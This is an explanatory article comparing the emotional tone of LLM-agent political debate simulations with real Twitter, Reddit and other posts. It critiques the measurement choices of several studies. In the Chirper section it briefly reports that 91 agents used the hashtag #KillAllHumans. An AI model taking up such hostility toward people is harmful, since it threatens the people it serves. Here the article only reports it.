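# Why simulated political debates between language models are calmer than real ones

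## What a simulated debate is and what emotional intensity means

A simulated political debate is an experiment in which a large language model (LLM), the kind of program behind ChatGPT, writes the messages of many invented people who argue about an issue. Each invented person is an LLM agent, which consists of the model, a prompt that tells it whom to play, usually some stored memory, and a set of allowed actions such as posting or following. Researchers have staged these debates about abortion, universal basic income and elections, using from a few dozen to several hundred agents. The agents often take opposing sides, as people do, but their tone can be oddly calm. *ScioMind* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) simulated the reaction to the overturning of *Roe v. Wade*, the ruling that had legalised abortion across the United States. Its agents kept disagreeing in fairly neutral, structured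 prose, while anger and fear dominated the real posts.

### Why researchers simulate debates

Outside researchers can rarely change how a real platform works. Larooij and Törnberg (2025) point out in *Can We Fix Social Media?* that observational data cannot show how the same discussion would have gone under a different feed algorithm. The big platforms have also cut back access to their data. Larooij and Törnberg therefore built a minimal platform with 500 agents that could post, repost and follow, and tested six changes to it, including a chronological feed and hidden follower counts.

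Researchers also use simulations to save money. In *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* (2026), 13,835 agents reacted to real Twitter posts over 20 steps while the researchers tested three ways of showing them more verified news. Moving news up the feed worked best. The researchers could compare another treatment, adding news posts, with a similar study of people, and the effects were in the same direction. A simulation used for screening only has to identify which designs are worth testing in an expensive human trial.

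Simulations of opinion are much older than language models. The classic versions represent a person as little more than a number that drifts toward the neighbours' numbers. These simulations are exact, but the people in them don't speak. Researchers use language models to supply the conversation, so if its emotional tone is wrong, the flaw is in the part the language models were meant to add.

### One round of a simulation

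Suppose the issue is whether states should be free to ban abortion. The program stores the opinion of an invented agent, a 34-year-old nurse called Maria, as −0.7 on a scale from −1 (firmly against) to 1 (firmly for).

Maria's persona goes at the top of the prompt that starts the round. In *From Caricature to Collective Artifact*, Michailidis, Törnberg and Santos (2026) write personas from real respondents' answers to the American National Election Studies, a long-running US survey. Each persona is a list of flat statements about age, religion, income, vote and party, such as "You are a strong Democrat." The researchers also tell the agent that it hates any politician or group the respondent rated 10 or below out of 100, and that it loves any rated 90 or above.

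The program can add memories below the persona. Yang and colleagues store memories for each agent and retrieve the four closest in meaning to the current topic. The feed comes next, and on the platform that Michailidis and colleagues used, it contains ten posts. One of the ten in Maria's feed might come from Tom, another invented agent, who writes, "I think each state should get to decide this. That's what elections are for."

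The model now generates an action. In Michailidis and colleagues' version, an agent can repost one of the ten posts, share a news headline with a comment, or do nothing. After reposting, it also decides whether to follow the post's author. Other simulations allow direct replies. In this example, Maria replies to Tom.

Tom's agent "reads" the reply only in the sense that the program pastes it into a later prompt. Whether Maria's −0.7 travels with the text is up to the designer. Donkers and Ziegler (2025), in *Human-Agent Interaction in Synthetic Social Networks*, keep it hidden. A separate call to the language model estimates what stance the message expresses, and Tom's opinion then moves in response to the estimate, which may be wrong. Write d for the reader's opinion minus the estimated stance of the message, and σ for the reader's tolerance of disagreement. The shift in opinion is

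Δo = tanh(d(d² − σ²))

A gap smaller than σ pulls the reader toward the message, and a larger gap pushes the reader away. Put Tom at 0.2 with a tolerance of 0.8. A message at 0 moves Tom down to about 0.08. Maria's reply, if the model places it correctly at −0.7, moves Tom up to about 0.35, further from Maria than before. (In the full version σ shrinks when an agent with strong convictions meets a milder message from its own side.)

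*Can LLMs Emulate Human Belief Dynamics?* (2026) uses a language model instead of an equation to update each agent's rating of a statement. The prompt contains the agent's persona, its current rating (0 to 4), the reason for that rating, and its neighbours' ratings and reasons. The model returns a new rating and a sentence or two of explanation.

Either way, the program saves the new opinions, memories and follower links, and the next round begins. Yang and colleagues also have each agent write a short reflection on the messages it received and how far its beliefs moved. They add this reflection to the agent's memory for use in later prompts. Michailidis and colleagues ran most of their simulations with 500 agents for 5,000 steps.

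### The same stance, written twice

Here are two replies that Maria's agent might send, both invented:

> I wouldn't leave this to state legislatures. Bans push abortions across state lines instead of ending them, and the burden falls on women who can't take a week off work. A national standard with clear medical exceptions would be fairer.

> So my body goes on the ballot now? I held a girl's hand while she nearly bled to death and the lawyers argued. I am sick with rage at you people. You don't care if we die, you just want to win.

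Both replies oppose state bans, and a survey question could put both at −0.7, but one offers a proposal while the other expresses fury and contempt for Tom's whole side. The equation above uses only the estimated stance. If the evaluating model scores both replies at −0.7, Tom's opinion moves by the same amount either way. If it scores the angry reply as a more extreme position, the anger does affect his opinion, but only because it was counted as stance.

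A designer can also tie emotional wording to the strength of an agent's stored opinion. In Donkers and Ziegler's design, agents with opinions below 0.3 in either direction are told to argue in a balanced way and admit uncertainty, while those above 0.7 are told to use strongly emotional language and portray opposing views as threats. In a related experiment, reported in *Understanding Online Polarization Through Human-Agent Interaction in a Synthetic LLM-Based Social Network*, Donkers and Ziegler (2025) gave 122 people ten minutes on a platform that agents had filled with posts about universal basic income. People who saw the polarised version rated its emotionality at 3.58 out of 5 on average, against 2.44 for the moderate version, the largest difference on anything they rated. Because the agents were instructed to write emotionally, this is not evidence that an agent with a strong opinion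 will write heatedly without being told to.

### Where an agent's voice comes from

Which of Maria's replies appears depends on how developers trained the model and on what the researcher put in the prompt.

A base model is a language model trained only to predict text. Barolo (2026), in *From Tokens to Agents*, describes such a model as a map of the statistical distribution of human language, in which the more common a pattern is in the training data, the more often the model produces it. Most of that data comes from the open web. In Dolma, a published training corpus of three trillion tokens (chunks of words), about 85% of the tokens come from pages in the web archive Common Crawl. That much web text presumably includes plenty of furious argument about abortion, which a base model could continue in the same tone.

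Post-training turns a base model into an assistant. Developers train it on example answers, then on human or AI judgements about which answers are better, and on safety rules. This training affects how the model writes as well as what it writes. GPT-4o-mini, which powers the agents in the main experiments by Larooij and Törnberg and by Michailidis and colleagues, was also post-trained.

A persona is text in the prompt, so it doesn't change the parameters set by this training. Maria and Tom are the same model given different opening paragraphs.

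### Four things "polarised" can mean

Researchers call a debate polarised on at least four different grounds, and a debate can meet one of them without the others.

They may mean opposed *stances*, the positions people take, regardless of how heatedly they express them. Yang and colleagues measure polarisation as the variance of the agents' beliefs. If half the agents are at −0.7 and half at 0.7, the variance is 0.49 whichever reply Maria sends.

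Emotional intensity may mean *dislike of the other side*, or affective polarisation. The review *Measuring affective polarization* (2026) defines this as how much partisans like their own party relative to their dislike of opposing ones. Surveys often use a "feeling thermometer" from 0 to 100 and subtract the rating of the other party from the rating of one's own. According to the review, small choices shift the result, such as whether people rating the other side have engaged ideologues or ordinary voters in mind. *Partisan Animosity as Blame* (Alam and Gill, 2026) reports that disagreement and dislike are only moderately related, partly because groups can differ over welfare policy without hating each other. Groups can also become more moderate on the issues while their antipathy grows, as *Development and Validation of the Affective Polarization Scale* describes.

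Or they may mean *emotional or hostile language* in the text itself. The emotion that readers or classifiers find there is called expressed emotion. The term applies whatever the writer feels, so we can use it for LLM agents without settling whether they feel anything. Researchers use hostile language as a rough proxy for dislike between parties, which *Opinion dynamics* (2025), a review of the field, calls a first approach. The proxy is imprecise because people can write politely about a party they loathe or use hostile language with people they like.

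The last sense is *segregated networks*, in which people connect mainly with their own side. The usual measure is the E-I index, which is the number of links between the parties minus the number within them, divided by the total. A value of −1 means complete segregation. Larooij and Törnberg got an average of −0.84, meaning about 8 in every 100 links were cross-party. They were studying who follows whom and whose posts spread, and the index doesn't measure whether those posts were courteous or vicious.

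Michailidis and colleagues gave the clearest demonstration that these measures can change separately within one simulation. They deleted political lines from their personas a layer at a time. With full personas, the agents' thermometer gap was 15 points wider than that of the survey respondents they represented. Deleting the love and hate lines brought the gap down to the survey value but left the network as segregated as before. Republican agents followed the other party at roughly the rate seen on real Twitter only after the researchers also removed the line stating party identity. Democratic agents did so only after the line about their vote was removed too, and by then the thermometer gap had fallen below the survey's. No version matched every benchmark. The benchmarks are imperfect, since the Twitter data cover legislators and people who follow politicians, but better data would not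 change the finding that different lines in the persona affected different measures.

Donkers and Ziegler also found that follower networks could split while opinions stayed only moderately polarised. So the claim that a simulation polarised like a real public is incomplete unless its author says how they measured polarisation.

### Valence, arousal, intensity and toxicity

Emotional language varies in valence, which is how pleasant or unpleasant an emotion is, and arousal, which is how excited or calm it is. *The NRC Valence, Arousal, and Dominance (NRC-VAD) Lexicon* lists human-derived scores on both for more than 20,000 English words. *Using large language models to estimate features of multi-word expressions* (2024) draws on an older set of ratings, in which "calm" and "dull" have some of the lowest arousal scores and "gun" and "insanity" some of the highest.

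A text can be negative without being intense. *Evaluating Human-LLM Representation Alignment* (2025) gives the example of a complaint about a banana plant turning brown, which has very low valence and low arousal. A lot of political writing is also negative but calm, such as "The policy has had regrettable effects on rural hospitals."

*Emotion Intensities in Tweets* (Mohammad and Bravo-Marquez, 2017) defines intensity as the degree or amount of a particular emotion and explicitly separates it from arousal. Deep grief, for example, can be intense but involve little arousal. To measure intensity, participants read four tweets at a time and chose which expressed the most of an emotion and which the least. A tweet's score is the share of times people chose it as most intense minus the share of times they chose it as least intense, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Scores from two random halves of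 the judgements correlated at about 0.80 for anger and 0.85 to 0.88 for fear, joy and sadness. People therefore agreed somewhat less about anger, which is a problem for research on political argument.

Other projects have annotators rate emotions directly. In *SemEval-2025 Task 11* (2025), a shared test for emotion-detection systems, annotators rated each emotion from 0 (none) to 3 (high), and an emotion counted as present only if at least two annotators marked it and the average rating was above 0.5. The annotation guide in *BRIGHTER* (2025), a collection of emotion datasets in 28 languages, uses a pang of annoyance at a delay as its example of slight anger. Its example of high anger describes a man killed by a shotgun blast through a door, but contains no angry words. Readers evidently judge emotion by the events in a text as well as its tone, so a calm post about women dying in hospital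 might still score as emotional.

Word-counting methods can also make a calm post look intense because of its subject. *Language-based Valence and Arousal Expressions between the United States and China* (2024) scores a post by adding up the ratings of its words, weighted by how often each occurs. It reports that very pleasant and very unpleasant words in the NRC lexicon usually have high arousal too, which is a reason to use valence as a stand-in for intensity. But a sober legal post about exceptions for rape may need words like "rapist", which has a valence of 1.3 on a scale from 1 to 9 in the older ratings. Such words would lower the post's valence however calm the writer was.

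A toxicity score is a classifier's estimate, from 0 to 1, of how likely a comment is to be rude or disrespectful enough to drive people out of a conversation. Toxicity overlaps with anger, but not reliably. A comment can be intense without insulting anyone, such as "I'm shaking, I can't sleep, I'm so angry about this ruling," or it can insult someone calmly, such as "People like Tom shouldn't be allowed to vote."

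Maria's angry reply is easy to tell from the policy version because it is negative, aroused, intense and probably toxic all at once. Most posts are harder to classify. An emotion's strength (its affective intensity) is also distinct from its type and its frequency. A simulation could produce angry posts as often as Twitter users do, but with irritation where a person would be livid. Counting posts labelled "angry" would not reveal the difference.

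## One simulation compared with Twitter: the Roe v. Wade case

In Yang and colleagues' abortion simulation, the lasting disagreement comes from an equation that largely governs what the agents believe, while the calm tone comes from the language model that writes their messages.

### How the agents hold their positions

Each agent belongs to one of four groups: citizens, government, business or education. Yang and colleagues draw each agent's personality at random around its group's averages for the "Big Five" traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism), which are scored from 0 to 1. Government agents average 0.8 on conscientiousness and 0.3 on neuroticism, the tendency to feel anxious or upset. Citizens average 0.5 on both. A third of the agents start out supportive, a third neutral and a third opposed. Before they start, the program fills their long-term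 memories from a collection of social media text.

An agent's belief runs from −1 (strongly pro-life) to 1 (strongly pro-choice). After each round the program updates it:

b′ = (1 − ρ)[(1 − λ)b + λS] + ρm

Here b is the current belief, S is an average of the neighbours' beliefs, and λ sets how far the agent follows them. The new term is m, the memory anchor, which represents the belief that the agent's past experience has led it to. The program can compute m as a running average of past beliefs, from the long-term memories most relevant to the topic, or from a mix of the two. The anchoring strength, ρ, lies between 0.05 and 0.5, and is higher for conscientious agents and lower for open-minded ones.

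In the average S, neighbours count for more if the agent trusts them and if their beliefs are close to its own. On this scale Maria, the nurse who opposes state bans, would be at 0.7 and Tom at −0.2. Add a colleague, Ana, at 0.5, and let Maria trust both equally. Ana is 0.2 away, so she gets a weight of 0.8, while Tom is 0.9 away and gets 0.1. The average is then (0.8 × 0.5 − 0.1 × 0.2) / 0.9, or about 0.42. The algorithm that Yang and colleagues publish sets λ to 1 in effect, so without an anchor Maria would move all the way to 0.42. With an anchor at 0.7 and ρ at 0.3 she moves only to 0.51. (The researcher can also set a cut-off beyond which a neighbour has no influence, which this example ignores.)

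The equation in this simulation, like the one in Donkers and Ziegler's design, depends on positions and not on wording, so disagreement can persist without anyone sounding angry.

The agents' disagreement persisted in the abortion runs. The variance of their beliefs was about 0.356, and their average stance stayed at almost exactly zero. Yang and colleagues describe this as a stable structure of several clusters, citing a bimodality coefficient (which measures whether a distribution has two peaks) of 0.56. But beliefs spread evenly along the whole scale would have a variance of 0.33 and a coefficient of 0.556. The figures are therefore good evidence that the agents didn't converge, but much weaker evidence that they formed separate camps.

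Yang and colleagues credit the anchor, based on an ablation, which removes a component to see what it contributes. Without anchoring, agents mostly averaged their neighbours' beliefs, and the opposing groups soon converged near neutral. With anchoring, the variance in beliefs was 0.35, and 60% of agents held beliefs at least 0.6 from zero. The paper reports no emotion figures for the version without anchors, so we don't know whether an agent that holds firmly to its position also writes more heatedly, though nothing in the equation would make it do so.

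### The emotions in the messages

Yang and colleagues compared the simulation with tweets about the ruling from a public dataset on Kaggle, a data-sharing site. The table shows the share of each emotion. The last column gives the simulation's shares recalculated without its neutral messages.

| Emotion | Simulation | Twitter | Simulation without neutral messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 40.2% | 0% | – |
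| Joy | 24.1% | 2.5% | 40.3% |
| Fear | 18.6% | 78.0% | 31.1% |
| Anger | 10.6% | 17.5% | 17.6% |
| Disgust | 2.5% | 0.5% | 4.2% |
| Surprise | 2.5% | 0.5% | 4.2% |
| Sadness | 1.5% | 1.0% | 2.5% |

Yang and colleagues report only percentages, but these would match whole numbers of messages if 199 came from the simulation and 200 from Twitter. For example, 80 of 199 messages is 40.2%, and 156 of 200 tweets is 78%. Two hundred tweets would be a tiny sample of the debate. Chang, Rao and colleagues (2023), in *#RoeOverturned*, published a dataset of 74 million tweets on abortion rights from the year around the ruling. Still, a random sample of 200 would be enough to tell 78% fear from 19%. The choice of tweets and the way the researchers labelled them matter more than the sample size.

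Yang and colleagues also report a gap in sentiment, with 97% of tweets negative against 33% of simulated messages. This looks like a second finding, but it is the same labels regrouped. Adding up anger, fear, sadness and disgust gives exactly the negative shares on both sides, and adding joy to surprise gives the positive ones. (Counting surprise as positive is odd for a court ruling that dismayed so many people.)

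### How far apart the two distributions are

Yang and colleagues summarise the emotion gap with several measures of overlap. The simplest to work through is the weighted Jaccard similarity, which is 1 for identical distributions and 0 for distributions with nothing in common. For each emotion, take the smaller of the two shares and add these up. Going down the table with unrounded figures, that is

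0 + 0.025 + 0.1859 + 0.1055 + 0.005 + 0.005 + 0.01 = 0.3364

Then add up the larger shares, which come to 1.6635. Dividing the first sum by the second gives 0.202.

The Jensen–Shannon divergence compares each distribution with the average of the two. If p is an emotion's share in the simulation, q its share on Twitter and a the average of p and q, the emotion contributes

½ [p ln(p/a) + q ln(q/a)]

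For fear, p is 0.186, q is 0.78 and a is 0.483, so the contribution is ½(−0.177 + 0.374), or about 0.098. Neutral contributes 0.139, joy 0.051, and the other four emotions together 0.012. The total is 0.30 natural units (nats), or 0.43 bits.

Yang and colleagues report a "JSD" of 0.548, which is the square root of 0.30. It is therefore the Jensen–Shannon *distance* in natural units, which has a maximum of about 0.83. Reading it as a divergence in bits, which has a maximum of 1, would overstate the gap.

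Both measures treat all emotions as equally different, so replacing fear with joy counts as no worse an error than replacing it with sadness. *Whose Emotions and Moral Sentiments Do Language Models Reflect?* (2024), an earlier study that compared language models with tweets about *Roe*, deals with this by placing eleven emotions around a circle and scoring how close they are. That may not be fairer here, because on that circle fear is as far from sadness as it is from joy, and anger is directly opposite fear, even though people frightened by the ruling were often furious too.

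### The missing neutral tweets

The neutral category accounts for nearly half of the divergence, so the absence of neutral tweets matters a lot. If just 5% of the tweets in the source dataset were neutral, a random sample of 200 would contain none about once in 28,000 tries.

Other researchers did find neutral tweets about the ruling. Mane, Yue and colleagues (2022), in *Examination of the Public's Reaction on Twitter*, analysed about 500,000 tweets from the weeks around the leak of the draft opinion and the final decision. They trained a classifier partly on tweets that people had marked as positive or not and as negative or not, with everything else counting as neutral. Neutral was the largest category. Ujah, Olaore and colleagues (2023), in *Examining ethno-racial attitudes of the public in Twitter discourses*, scored tweets using a list of words rated as positive or negative. Of the roughly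 20,900 tweets they studied, all of which mentioned both the ruling and race, only 619 were scored as neutral. The two studies differ in both subject and method, and a single loaded word is enough for a word list to score a tweet as positive or negative.

The choice of classifier can have the same effect. On the model-sharing site Hugging Face, the *Emotion English DistilRoBERTa-base* page describes a classifier with the same seven labels as the table above. The classifier on the *distilbert emotion* page has no neutral label, so it has to assign an emotion to every text, even a bare headline. Where neutral is an option, it can be very common. In the test data for a third classifier, on the *roberta base go emotions* page, 1,787 examples are neutral and only 141 express surprise.

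Yang and colleagues don't explain how they labelled the emotions in the tweets, and it's also unclear how the simulated messages were labelled. In their algorithm, the language model returns an emotion with each message, but the output format in the published prompt has no field for one. The agents may have labelled their own messages, with neutral as an option, while a classifier without that option labelled the tweets. If so, much of the 40-point gap in neutrality would be an artefact of the labelling.

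As a rough check, the last column of the table leaves out the neutral messages. Anger is then nearly equal, at 17.6% in the simulation and 17.5% on Twitter. The simulation still has too little fear (31% against 78%) and much too much joy (40% against 2.5%). The Jensen–Shannon distance falls from 0.55 to 0.41, and the weighted Jaccard similarity rises from 0.20 to 0.36.

This assumes that the neutral messages would have split among the emotions in the same proportions as the others. They might not have, but even if a classifier had labeled all 80 as fear, fear would have reached only 59%, well below Twitter's 78%. Joy would be at least 24% however the neutral messages were reassigned. So the gaps in fear and joy don't depend on how the neutral messages are classified, but the gap in anger may.

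### Whether the tweets are a good benchmark

That check takes the Twitter column as given, and other studies of the same ruling found quite different mixtures. Digital Planet, a research group at Tufts University, reports in Digital Planet's *Roe v. Wade Supreme Court Decision* that disgust and sadness made up more than three quarters of the emotions on Twitter. In the sample that Yang and colleagues used they make up 1.5%. Ujah and colleagues found that trust was the most common emotion, at about 20%, followed by anticipation and then joy at 15.5%, which puts fear below 15.5%. (They counted emotional words, not tweets, and left out the word "abortion" because word lists rate it so negatively.)

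Some of this variation is measurement error. In *The Pulse of Mood Online*, Guo, He and colleagues (2024) tested two ways of labelling emotions, a word list and a trained model, against human judgements of tweets from Los Angeles. They used the F1 score, which combines the share of a classifier's labels that are right with the share of true cases it finds. A perfect classifier scores 1. The word list averaged 0.15 and the trained model 0.42. I would trust the trained model more, but 0.42 is still not high. When they applied their model to 12 million abortion tweets from 2022, they found strong emotional reactions to the ruling and to state abortion bans.

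The results also depend on whose posts the researchers collect. Rao, Wang and Lerman (2025) studied nearly 10 million tweets for *Gendered Divides in Online Discussions about Reproductive Rights* and found that men expressed more anger and disgust, while women expressed more fear and sadness. A sample with more women would therefore tend to show more fear. *Reddit After Roe* (2026) found that the leading emotions on Reddit, where many of the posts about abortion came from people looking for information, were nervousness, confusion, fear, sadness and curiosity.

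The 78% fear figure comes from one small sample, labelled by an unknown method. Mane and colleagues, Ujah and colleagues and Digital Planet used different methods and all found that the reaction on Twitter was more negative than positive, so that is the safer conclusion. The simulation was also slightly more negative than positive, at 33% to 27%.

### What a label leaves out

The shares also don't measure how intense the emotion was. The logs that Yang and colleagues publish include a pro-choice agent, Citizen_3, with a belief of 0.716 and the emotion "Anger / Outrage". Its message begins "I totally get the outrage from those pro-choice advocates". The agent attributes the outrage to other people and calls it "spot-on", then worries about healthcare. Citizen_7, labeled "Fear / Anxiety", calls the ruling "pretty scary" for women it knows, then adds, "Let's not overreact; we need facts first."

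The human posts could be far more heated than the simulated ones even where the shares match, as they do for anger once the neutral messages are removed. They could also, in principle, be less heated, since a classifier might label a tweet as fearful because of one worried phrase. Nobody has rated the strength of emotion in these two sets of messages. Yang and colleagues base their claim that human discourse was more intense on their own reading of the texts and on the shares, which can't establish it.

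Measuring hostility would be one way to make the comparison closer. *Polarized Online Discourse on Abortion* (2023) looks at anger, toxicity, obscenities and insults in 3.5 million original tweets. Citizen_3's message would presumably score low on the last three.

Another problem in the logs is that some emotions don't fit the agent's stance. Citizen_2 is strongly pro-life (−0.807), so you'd expect it to welcome the ruling, but it is "not thrilled" and frustrated, and worries about the cost of living. Comparing the overall shares of each emotion would not show this, because frustration counts toward the total whichever side expresses it.

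### Possible causes

Yang and colleagues suggest that the AI provider's safety policy is partly responsible. They say the provider freezes an agent once its responses become too extreme. They don't test this explanation, and they report neither a count of blocked messages nor a comparison with a model under different rules. The policy they cite is also Google's, although they ran the language model through OpenAI.

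Blocking also doesn't explain the numbers well. If the agents had produced the same mix of emotions as the tweets, with 2.5% joy, and a filter had then removed the fearful and angry messages, the agents would have had to write about 1,900 messages to end up with 48 joyful ones. The filter would have blocked around 1,800 of them. Blocking also couldn't create the 80 neutral messages. Safety training, which changes the words a model chooses, is a more plausible explanation than a filter, but this experiment doesn't test that either.

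Part of the gap may have a simpler explanation in the prompt. Under its instructions, government agents are to focus on strategic policy analysis, business agents on economic implications, and education agents on evidence and research. A human press officer with those instructions would also write in a neutral, structured way. In one logged message, a government agent calls the ruling "deeply concerning" and refers to "our administration". Very few of the tweets probably came from people in such a role.

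The roles probably can't explain all of it, though. Yang and colleagues don't say how many agents were in each group in the abortion simulation, but in their simulation of Australia's social media ban, 34 of the 43 agents were citizens. If the mix was the same here and each agent wrote the same number of messages, the institutional agents would have written about 42 of the 199 messages. Even if all of those were neutral, citizens would still have written nearly half of the 80 neutral messages.

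Other parts of the prompt encourage emotion. They instruct the agent to write opinionated, direct messages and to let its current emotional state set the tone. They also ban phrases such as "common ground" and "balanced approach", presumably because the agents kept using them. Citizen_5 wrote "common ground" despite the ban. The instruction about emotional state may not help much, since the prompt describes an agent that was neutral in the previous round as neutral and tells it to write accordingly.

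The make-up of the simulated public also affects the comparison. Yang and colleagues split their agents' stances into equal thirds, so a third of the agents should be pleased about the ruling and another third undecided. Mane and colleagues note that Twitter users were more likely than other Americans to identify as Democrats, so tweets should contain less joy about the ruling than a balanced population would express. Some of the extra joy in the simulation could therefore be realistic for its population. A fairer test would compare pro-life agents with pro-life users and pro-choice agents with pro-choice users.

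The simulation also makes every agent respond in every round, so Citizen_7 had to write something even with a belief of 0.001. On Twitter, a moderate person with mixed feelings about the ruling could choose not to post, and people who feel strongly are presumably more likely to post. Rao and colleagues found that the leak of the draft opinion brought new people into the debate. Women from conservative states who joined after the leak were more supportive of abortion rights than the women from those states who had already been posting.

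## How model-written posts differ from human posts in emotion

The *Roe* comparison is based on one simulation and probably 200 tweets. Other researchers have compared much larger sets of human and generated text. Some had a model continue or answer a real person's post, so that the human and generated texts at least had the same subject.

### Climate posts from Twitter and Reddit

Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency of Responses and Continuations Generated by Large Language Models*, gave four models 12,200 tweets and 10,900 Reddit comments about climate change. They took a fixed number from each month so that a burst of posts after one event wouldn't dominate. The models were Google's Gemma 2, Meta's Llama 3 and Llama 3.3, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku.

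Each model did two tasks. In the continuation task, the researchers told it to assume it was the author and "continue to expand the passage as you understand it". In the reply task, they gave it the human text and no instructions. They then ran the human and generated texts through Emotion English DistilRoBERTa-base, the classifier with the same seven labels as the *Roe* table.

Two members of the team had already run the reply task on the same data, with GPT-4o as a fifth model, for *Artificial Intelligence and Civil Discourse* (Fan and Xu, 2025). The table combines the two papers' figures for Gemma and the Reddit comments.

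| Emotion of the human comment | Gemma's continuation has the same label (Xu and colleagues) | Gemma's reply is neutral (Fan and Xu) |
|---|---|---|
| Anger | 34% | 52% |
| Fear | 38% | – |
| Disgust | 22% | 58% |
| Sadness | 13% | 55% |
| Joy | 10% | 60% |
| Surprise | 1% | 68% |
| Neutral | 40% | 57% |

(Fan and Xu's text describes most of the percentages in the last column as replies that turned *angry*. That must be a slip, because they offer them as evidence of neutrality, and Xu and colleagues also report that over half of the comments in each emotional category got a neutral reply from Gemma.)

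The last row suggests that Gemma mostly replied in its usual tone and that the emotion of the comment made little difference. Its replies were neutral about as often when the comment was angry (52%) as when it was neutral (57%). This explanation is simpler than the one in both papers, which describe the model as moderating the emotional text it receives and returning a calmer one.

The continuations were less uniform. Gemma added some emotion to 60% of the neutral comments. Xu and colleagues also found that anger and fear generally scored higher in continuations than in replies. Even a one-line instruction to write as the author seems to have changed the tone.

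It is hard to say whether 34% is low for anger, because there is no human figure to compare it with. The two halves of an angry Reddit comment, if classified separately, would sometimes get different labels too. The researchers also did not look at how people had replied to the same comments, and many human replies to an angry post are presumably neutral.

The reply task also provides little evidence about how well the model imitates people, because the model had no instructions to imitate anyone. Without a persona, it answers a furious comment about carbon taxes as a chatbot. A prompt with Maria's persona would at least have included instructions to answer as a nurse with a view on the subject.

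### Whether anger rose or fell

Xu and colleagues compared the intensity of emotions using the probability that the classifier gave to each one. But this probability measures the classifier's confidence, not the strength of the emotion. "I'm a little annoyed about the new fuel tax" could score 0.95 for anger because it expresses no other emotion. The seven scores for a text add up to 1, so a furious, terrified post about a wildfire might score only 0.5 for anger, with the other 0.5 going to fear.

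Their results on anger also conflict. For Reddit, their table comparing model and human text shows lower anger scores for all four models in both tasks. Yet they write in the discussion that anger and fear increased in most cases, and in the limitations section that the overall proportion of anger increased in every case. Both could be true if anger labels became more common while the average score fell, but that would be odd, and they don't explain it.

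The table's Reddit and Twitter halves have the same seven rows of results under different emotion labels. For example, the row showing lower anger in all eight comparisons on Reddit appears as the row for disgust on Twitter. Seven rows could hardly match by chance, so at least one half must have the wrong labels or data. The generated texts scored higher than human ones on neutral in seven of the eight comparisons if the Twitter labels are right, but lower in five and higher in only two if the Reddit labels are right. The paper also discusses changes in optimism, which isn't one of the classifier's labels, so parts of the text may describe an earlier analysis with a different classifier.

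In Fan and Xu's tables, the models' replies score lower than human texts on both anger and *neutral*, for all five models on both platforms. The lower anger scores fit the idea that models are calmer, but the lower neutral scores don't. The signs in the tables may be the wrong way round. Fan and Xu interpret some of them that way in their text, for instance when they report that human tweets had higher fear scores than the replies. Reversing all the signs would make the replies more neutral than the human texts, but also angrier.

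I would therefore rely on these two papers only for the claim that a chatbot replying as itself usually sounds neutral. Their models also all date from 2024.

### Replies to the same political tweets

A better test of imitation compares a model's reply with the reply that a real person sent to the same post. *Next Reply Prediction X Dataset* (Münker, Schwager and colleagues, 2026) did this with tweets about American and German politics from the first half of 2023. Each prompt contained three tweets and one user's real replies to them, laid out as if the model had written those replies itself. A fourth tweet followed, with an instruction to reply in the same style and keep to the same views. The study compared 1,000 replies in each language from Qwen3 8B, a small model from Alibaba, with the users' real replies.

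The generated replies showed significantly more positive emotion than the human ones, even though this model had a role to play and real examples to copy. The missing role in the climate studies therefore can't fully explain a difference in tone.

Münker and colleagues then trained the model further on 5,000 real examples per language, which brought its replies closer to the human ones. The paper shows the emotion results only in a chart, so it is unclear how much closer the replies came in emotion. The closest available measure is a similarity score that combines topic, emotion and sentiment, where 1 is a perfect match. With the extra training, the score rose from 0.975 to 0.982 in English and from 0.970 to 0.987 in German. Shared topics may explain much of why the scores were high even before the training, since everyone in the sample was replying to political tweets.

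The human replies may also be milder than those on the platform as a whole. The researchers left out the 1% of users in the English data who replied most often, and the top 5% in the German data. If the most frequent repliers are among the angriest, the real gap is larger than the researchers measured.

### Toxic agents on Chirper

Other researchers have studied Chirper.ai, a social network on which every account is an LLM agent. People write a backstory for an agent and watch it post, reply and follow other agents. In 2023 the agents ran on ChatGPT, according to *Are you in a Masquerade?* (2023).

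Hashemi and Macy (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Collective Behaviors and Social Dynamics*, analysed 7 million posts that 32,000 of these agents wrote between April 2023 and May 2024. About 31% of the agents wrote at least one post with a toxicity score above 0.5. The average agent wrote about 220 posts, so an agent could be counted in the 31% even if almost all of its posts scored lower. Hashemi and Macy give no matching figure for people, so we can't tell from this figure whether agents are more or less toxic than human users.

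Hashemi and Macy compared how toxicity was spread among agents on Chirper and among people. Earlier research had found that most toxic posts by people come from a large number of moderately toxic users, and the same was true of the agents. But toxic agents were less likely than toxic people to be connected to each other. They measured this with the assortativity coefficient, which is 0 if accounts connect regardless of type and 1 if they connect only with their own type. When one toxic post was enough to count an account as toxic, the coefficient was 0.064 on Chirper, compared with 0.150 in a human network based on news and 0.125 in one based on the US midterm elections. When an account needed at least four toxic posts to count, the coefficient was 0.100 on Chirper, 0.228 in the news network and 0.200 in the midterm network.

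Toxic agents clustered only about half as much as toxic people did. A simulation could have a realistic number of toxic accounts and still lack the groups where hostile people mostly meet each other.

The agents' toxic posts sometimes had strange subjects as well. Humans were one of the main topics, and the leading hashtag on that topic was #KillAllHumans, which 91 agents used. This hostility raises a platform's toxicity figures but doesn't resemble a quarrel between two political sides.

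### The tone of Moltbook

More recent evidence comes from Moltbook, a copy of Reddit for agents that launched in January 2026. Its agents run on various models, and each agent's human operator can write its persona. *Social Simulacra in the Wild* (Goyal, Pal and colleagues, 2026) compared five Moltbook communities with the Reddit communities of the same name over the same two weeks. It counted words by category in about 74,000 posts and comments from Moltbook and 190,000 from Reddit.

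Anger words made up 0.9% of the words in Reddit posts and 0.2% in Moltbook posts, which is 77% less. In comments the difference was 81%. Negative emotion words as a whole were 64% less common in Moltbook posts and 55% less common in Moltbook comments, and swearing was more than 90% less common in both. Some writers may use these words because their subject is grim, not because they are angry, but comparing communities on the same topic reduces that problem, and a word list is unlikely to misidentify swearing.

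The gaps remained when Goyal and colleagues limited how much text each author could contribute to the analysis. Without that limit, a few agents could have distorted these figures, since the most active 1% of Moltbook authors wrote 48% of the text.

Positive words were also less common on Moltbook, by 31% in posts and 19% in comments. This may be misleading, because function words such as "the" and "of" were also 26% to 32% less common, which might mean that the texts contained more code, links or foreign words that the word lists don't cover. If we roughly correct for this by scaling the other categories up by the same proportion, anger words are still about 70% less common on Moltbook, but positive words are nearly level in posts and almost 20% more common in comments.

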